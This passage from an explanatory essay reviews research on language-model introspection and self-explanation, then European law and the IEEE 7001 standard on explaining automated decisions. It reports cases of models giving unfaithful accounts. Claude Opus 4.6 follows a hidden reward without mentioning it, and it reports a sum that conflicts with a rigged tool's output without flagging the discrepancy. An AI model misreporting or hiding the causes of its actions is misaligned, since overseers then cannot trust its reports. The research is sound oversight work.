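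Another of Lindsey's experiments is similar to an operator asking, "Did you mean to do that?" The researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. If they also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on both its earlier internal state and whether the word fitted the conversation.

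### Alternatives to introspection

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared a question about injected thoughts with a factual question whose answer was no. Before any special training, injection pushed the answers to both questions towards yes by almost exactly the same amount in all 40 settings. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions, so this explanation fits some models better than others.

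*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces what happens inside models that detect injections. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance, then suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

This ability came from post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Before that stage, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported detecting an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The finished assistant gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at the strength used for this comparison. When Macar and colleagues removed its learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%.

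A model's denial is therefore weak evidence, because it depends partly on how developers trained the model to talk about itself. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers injected a "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour and that they could detect in its activations. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training, it rarely reported the state more often than in matched controls, and never by more than 2.2 percentage points.

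Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models could detect a disturbance from an injected concept without reliably identifying the concept.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models could at least tell an internal disturbance from strange input. They added trials that left the activations alone but included an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these instructions as injected thoughts. Even when they could answer that the prompt had been manipulated, the models could not reliably distinguish the two cases. Llama 3.1 70B mostly chose injection, and Qwen3 32B mostly chose no intervention.

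Singh and colleagues compare introspection with reflection in programming languages, which requires a program to have a description of its own state. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded a threshold would detect many injections without such a description. Its reports would be grounded in the model's internal state and might be useful to an operator, but the rule could not explain how the model added two numbers.

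Newer experiments require the model to locate the disturbance, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain correct answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, altered the activations at one of ten positions in a text, or at none. Three models identified the right position in 44% to 66% of altered trials on average, whereas guessing among the positions would succeed in 10%. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of unaltered trials. Separate parts of the network influenced whether the model reported a change and which position it named.

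Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tested how hard this kind of task is (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, November 2026). They altered one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify it from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own accuracy was 11.1%, no better than chance. The trained model later reached 89.6%. But the classifier was right 37.2% of the time even on a network with random weights.

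The injected pattern was four times the size of normal activity and left a trace that was easy to read. So a model can pass this test without being able to report on ordinary computation, where the relevant information may be much harder to extract. Rubin and colleagues also found that the model's score fell to 37.7% when they injected the pattern a few layers later.

### Stating weights that nobody wrote down

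In an experiment without artificial disturbances, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices according to hidden weights, then asked the models to state those weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated and extended this work in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*.

The researchers trained models to choose for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five attributes. An option's score was the sum of its attributes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its weight.

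Suppose only noise and price matter, with weights of −0.8 and −0.2. A quiet, expensive machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.9 scores −0.34. A loud, cheap one with noise 0.7 and price 0.3 scores −0.62, so Samsa should buy the quiet one. If the weights were swapped, the cheap one would score higher, at −0.38 against −0.76.

The training data contained only choices like this, never the weights. Because the weights were random, the model could not guess them from what people usually want in a washing machine. The researchers asked for the weights in a separate conversation, so the model could not work them out from its earlier choices either.

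The results for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, at two points in training, are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choices and the assigned weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Model's stated weights and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could state how it was choosing. Smaller versions also learned to choose well, but the same training did not make their reports accurate. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the stated weights correlated negatively with the weights the models actually used. An operator could not have judged from the quality of a version's choices whether to believe its reports.

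Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the networks, using 32 pairs of models trained on the same character. In models that reported accurately, choosing and reporting both depended most on layer 38. In the others, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. A measure of how much the two tasks used the same components averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for its existing language machinery to use.

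This would be a partial version of MYCIN's guarantee, where the same rule produced both the question and the explanation. But it developed only in some models, and nobody designed it. Singh and colleagues add that the reports could come from stored knowledge about the model's preferences rather than from observing a decision as it happens. Such reports would help an operator who asks how much weight an agent generally gives to price, but not one who asks why it bought a particular machine.

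### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model can appear to introspect without access to its internal states. For example, a model can sometimes state its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes research showing that another model can infer the temperature just as well from the prompt and the first model's text. The first model may therefore be inferring the temperature from how erratic its writing is.

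The standard control therefore compares a model with an outsider that has the same evidence. If the model does better, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outsider cannot recover from the model's behaviour.

Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second to predict the first from records of that behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models about grammar. A model's stated judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

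Binder's result has a fairly simple explanation. A model can predict its own answer by starting to work it out internally, which an outsider cannot do. The prediction would then be accurate but would not explain why the model gives that answer.

Newer results are less favourable to privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Training on its own behaviour made each model much better at predicting it, but the other model did just as well when trained on the same behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Answers to questions about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave,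 but not at identifying which tendencies were their own.

If an outsider can predict an agent's behavior as well as the agent does, an operator can ask the outsider instead of relying on the agent's own account. But a description that fits every AI assistant won't help the operator notice when a particular agent behaves unusually.

### Training a model to describe its own computation

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models the missing ability by training them to describe what their features represent, how their internal activations affect one another, and which input words influenced an output. They took the correct answers from existing methods for analysing networks. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds.

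A model generally learned to explain its own internal computation better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable. This is evidence of privileged access. The results on behaviour may have been different because other models have less evidence about a model's internal computation than about its behaviour.

The third kind of description is the most relevant to an operator because it could reveal influences that models often fail to mention, as the hint test shows. But a model trained this way will also learn the mistakes of the methods that supplied its training answers, so it can only be as reliable as they are.

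*Strangers to Themselves* reports that training a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour, but also changes the behaviour it is meant to predict.

### A second model that reads the first

Another approach is to train a separate model that takes the first model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, as in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025).

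A correct answer about a model's internal state may still be a guess based on the text. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the model reading the activations can reconstruct the surrounding text from them and answer from that. If it reports that the user is a nurse, it may have recovered a sentence about a hospital shift rather than a belief about the user. A better test is to ask about something the activations contain but the text does not, such as knowledge a model acquired in later training.

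Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions with known answers. One model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. The measure of success is:

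fraction explained = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 30, the score is 0.7. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is correct. Similarly, "the man who is late because of the trains" may be enough to identify a colleague who is actually late because he oversleeps.

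Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also used other checks. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the written descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the description reflected a cause of its choice.

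They also checked claims about the text the model was reading, and many were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might name a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different training signal that limits the growth of such errors.

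The descriptions are short paragraphs about topics, likely continuations and sometimes intentions. They are much more readable than a list of features, but nobody chose this level of abstraction with operators in mind. The system learned the style from summaries that another Claude model wrote for the first stage of training. Each description covers only the activation at one token. At 150 words per description, a 1,000-token answer would produce 150,000 words, or ten hours of reading.

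The researchers use the descriptions to form hypotheses, then test them by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the number, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The researchers then traced the features, as in the addition example, and found that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result. An operator reading the log could have seen that the tool returned 492 and the model reported 491, but not where the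 491 came from.

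## The legal duty to explain: a European court ruling, the AI Act and an engineering standard

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, even if the company behind it does not want to disclose its reasons. These people are often not operators, so they do not supervise the system, cannot stop it, and usually learn of a decision only afterwards. But they can contest the decision, and to do that they need to know what it was based on.

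### A phone contract for €10 a month

Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2025, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit check by a specialist firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, known as CK in the judgment, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

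The firm had told CK her score and that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. Vienna's city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had done enough, although it had told her nothing more.

CK took the matter to Vienna's administrative court, which found clear signs that the firm's information was not even true. Her score indicated very good credit, but the check behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought the firm should disclose at least:

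- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The list would contain other people's data. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much of this the law required.

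### Neither the formula nor every step

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision. The judges compared translations of "meaningful" and found that the Dutch word means useful and the Romanian word means relevant, while the English and German words can also mean easy to understand. They concluded that these meanings complement one another.

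The court also considered the purpose of the information. Article 22(3) lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. CK was therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. MYCIN's developers had run into the same problem with rule traces, and the CoBots' designers with robot logs. But the court also ruled that a complicated calculation does not excuse a firm from explaining a decision.

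As one possible solution, the court suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a firm gives each applicant between 0 and 100 points for age, sex and address, and accepts anyone with an average of at least 50. One woman's result looks like this:

| Factor | Her points | Points she would have needed, with the others unchanged |
|---|---|---|
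| Age | 70 | 80 |
| Sex | 60 | 70 |
| Address | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 46.7 | 50 |

The firm could truthfully tell her that the three factors counted equally, but it could tell every successful applicant the same thing. If it tells her that ten more points for her address would have been enough, she can check whether the firm has her current address, or argue that where she lives is a poor guide to whether she pays her bills.

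The method leaves the firm some choice about which changes to mention. Ten more points for sex would also have changed the result, so if men receive 70 points, the firm would have accepted a man of the same age and address. The court requires an explanation that lets the woman understand which of her data the firm used, so she would learn that her sex was a factor. The judgment does not specify whether the firm must describe the effect of changing each piece of data.

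This approach also works for a neural network. The firm can change the address, run the check again and compare the results, much as Debrief reran a pilot's decision with one fact removed. The firm doesn't need to translate the network's weights into words, but it does need to keep the version of the network that made the decision.

### Who can check the explanation

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A firm could not comply by giving a sensible general account of creditworthiness, of the kind Rex might have produced, if its program had reached the score in another way. The court applied this to the contradiction in CK's case. If the actual check produced a different result from the one the firm gave her, the firm has to explain how it reached that actual result.

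CK may not be able to verify such an explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to establish that the decision was really based on it, but the Court of Justice did not adopt that test. She can check that the firm's data about her are correct, but she has no general right to the formula or to other people's scores.

A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law. This is a sensible way to handle the problem of detail, because the customer receives a short explanation and someone with the time and expertise can compare it with the formula.

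However, it works only if the customer persists. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's judgment. The national court then still had to settle the dispute in line with that judgment, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Three duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The *provider* develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. Three articles deal with understanding what it does:

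| Article | Who receives the information | What the Act requires | Date it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover its abilities and limits | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its abilities and limits, notice problems, interpret its output, and override or stop it | Same as Article 13 |
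| 86 | A person whom a decision significantly affects | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, set the dates for Articles 13 and 14. It postponed the original date for the listed uses, 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, so providers had little guidance on what would count as compliance.

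Some systems may never have to comply. If a provider puts a credit-scoring program on the market before the new date and does not significantly change its design, the rules for high-risk systems generally do not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

Many robots will come under other laws. Under the amendment, Articles 13 and 14 no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028. For aircraft, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

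### What would satisfy the three articles

A provider could probably satisfy Article 13 without explaining individual decisions. If a hospital knows what a risk score measures, how accurate it is and for which patients it is unreliable, its staff may be able to interpret the score well enough. If a system does give reasons, the article does not expressly require them to be the real ones, but there is a good argument that false reasons would breach it, since nobody can interpret an output correctly with a wrong account of how it was produced.

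Of the three, Article 14 comes closest to meeting an operator's needs. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as requiring that overseers know the system's capabilities and limitations, can detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on the system too much, and can stop or modify it. Checking that a system has a stop button is much easier than establishing whether people will use it in time. The paper cites research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 810 metres in that time.

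Explanations can also conflict with the duty to guard against over-reliance, since some pilots in NASA's experiment checked less when the display showed more information. A provider may therefore not improve oversight simply by adding reasons to the screen.

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, even when an employee makes the final decision. It does not apply where other EU law, such as the GDPR, already gives the same right. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that a program rated the loan as risky, that an employee reviewed the rating, and that high existing debt was the main reason for refusal.

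To be faithful, that explanation must describe the employee's role as accurately as the program's. If the employee approves every recommendation within seconds, the program has in effect made the decision, and "an employee reviewed the rating" is misleading. A court could interpret "meaningful" in Article 86 as the Court of Justice did in CK's case, even though the article does not contain the words "actually applied".

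It is also unclear how useful Article 86 is so far. The amendment did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk based on the listed uses do not apply until December 2027.

### Graded levels for each audience

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001. It goes further than either law on the question of detail by setting different requirements for different audiences. Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who helped start the project, based the standard on the principle that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision.

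Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. In shortened form, the levels for a robot's users and for accident investigators are:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
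| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A log, with times, of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

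An assessor checks whether the feature for each level is present. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, so a robot with a suitable manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling such a system "compliant" would be misleading, and want developers to report the level for each audience. An ethical risk assessment should determine which levels a system needs. In one of their examples, a company designing a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals decides that users don't need level 3, because the robot has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds.

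### Asking the robot why

Suppose a care robot stops suddenly in a corridor. At level 1, the user can read in the manual that the robot stops when someone comes too close. At level 3, the user can ask why it stopped, and it answers that someone stepped in front of it. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do if a chair were in the way, then put a chair there to check the answer. Users can therefore test the robot's predictions more easily than its reasons for something it has already done.

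If nobody had stepped in front of the robot and it had stopped because of a faulty sensor, a program that always gave the most common reason for stopping would answer wrongly, but the robot would still have the level 3 feature. However, the draft also defines transparency as information that is "honest" and relevant to the causes of an action, which rules out false or deceptive answers. This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, but it is much easier for an assessor to confirm that the robot answers questions than to confirm that its answers are true.

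The logs for investigators could help with this. At level 2, an investigator can find that the sensor reported an obstacle 30 centimetres away while a separate camera recording shows an empty corridor. Level 3 adds the robot's decision to stop, and level 4 adds the reason, which is that it detected a person. The investigator can then compare that reason with the sensor data. However, the levels for each audience are independent, so a robot could reach level 3 for users without keeping any log to check its answers against.

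Recording the reasons requires access to the robot's internal control processes, which outsiders do not normally have. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the recorders in driverless cars had shown investigators what went wrong but not why. Level 3 requires a standard log format, but in 2021 no general one existed for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposed one that covers sensor data, movements and control decisions.

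Even a level 4 log may not contain the real reason for a decision, because the shortened definition does not specify how the robot should determine what to record. If a log stored the sentence a driving model wrote before each manoeuvre, it would contain a reason for every decision, but tests of such models have found that the sentence may have little influence on the path.

The working group that wrote the draft disagreed about whether to ask for explanations in some cases. Some information is useful only in context, but a system that supplies the context is interpreting its own behaviour and may introduce errors or bias. An investigator at level 4 has the sensor readings as well as the system's interpretation, but a user at level 3 may have only the robot's answer.
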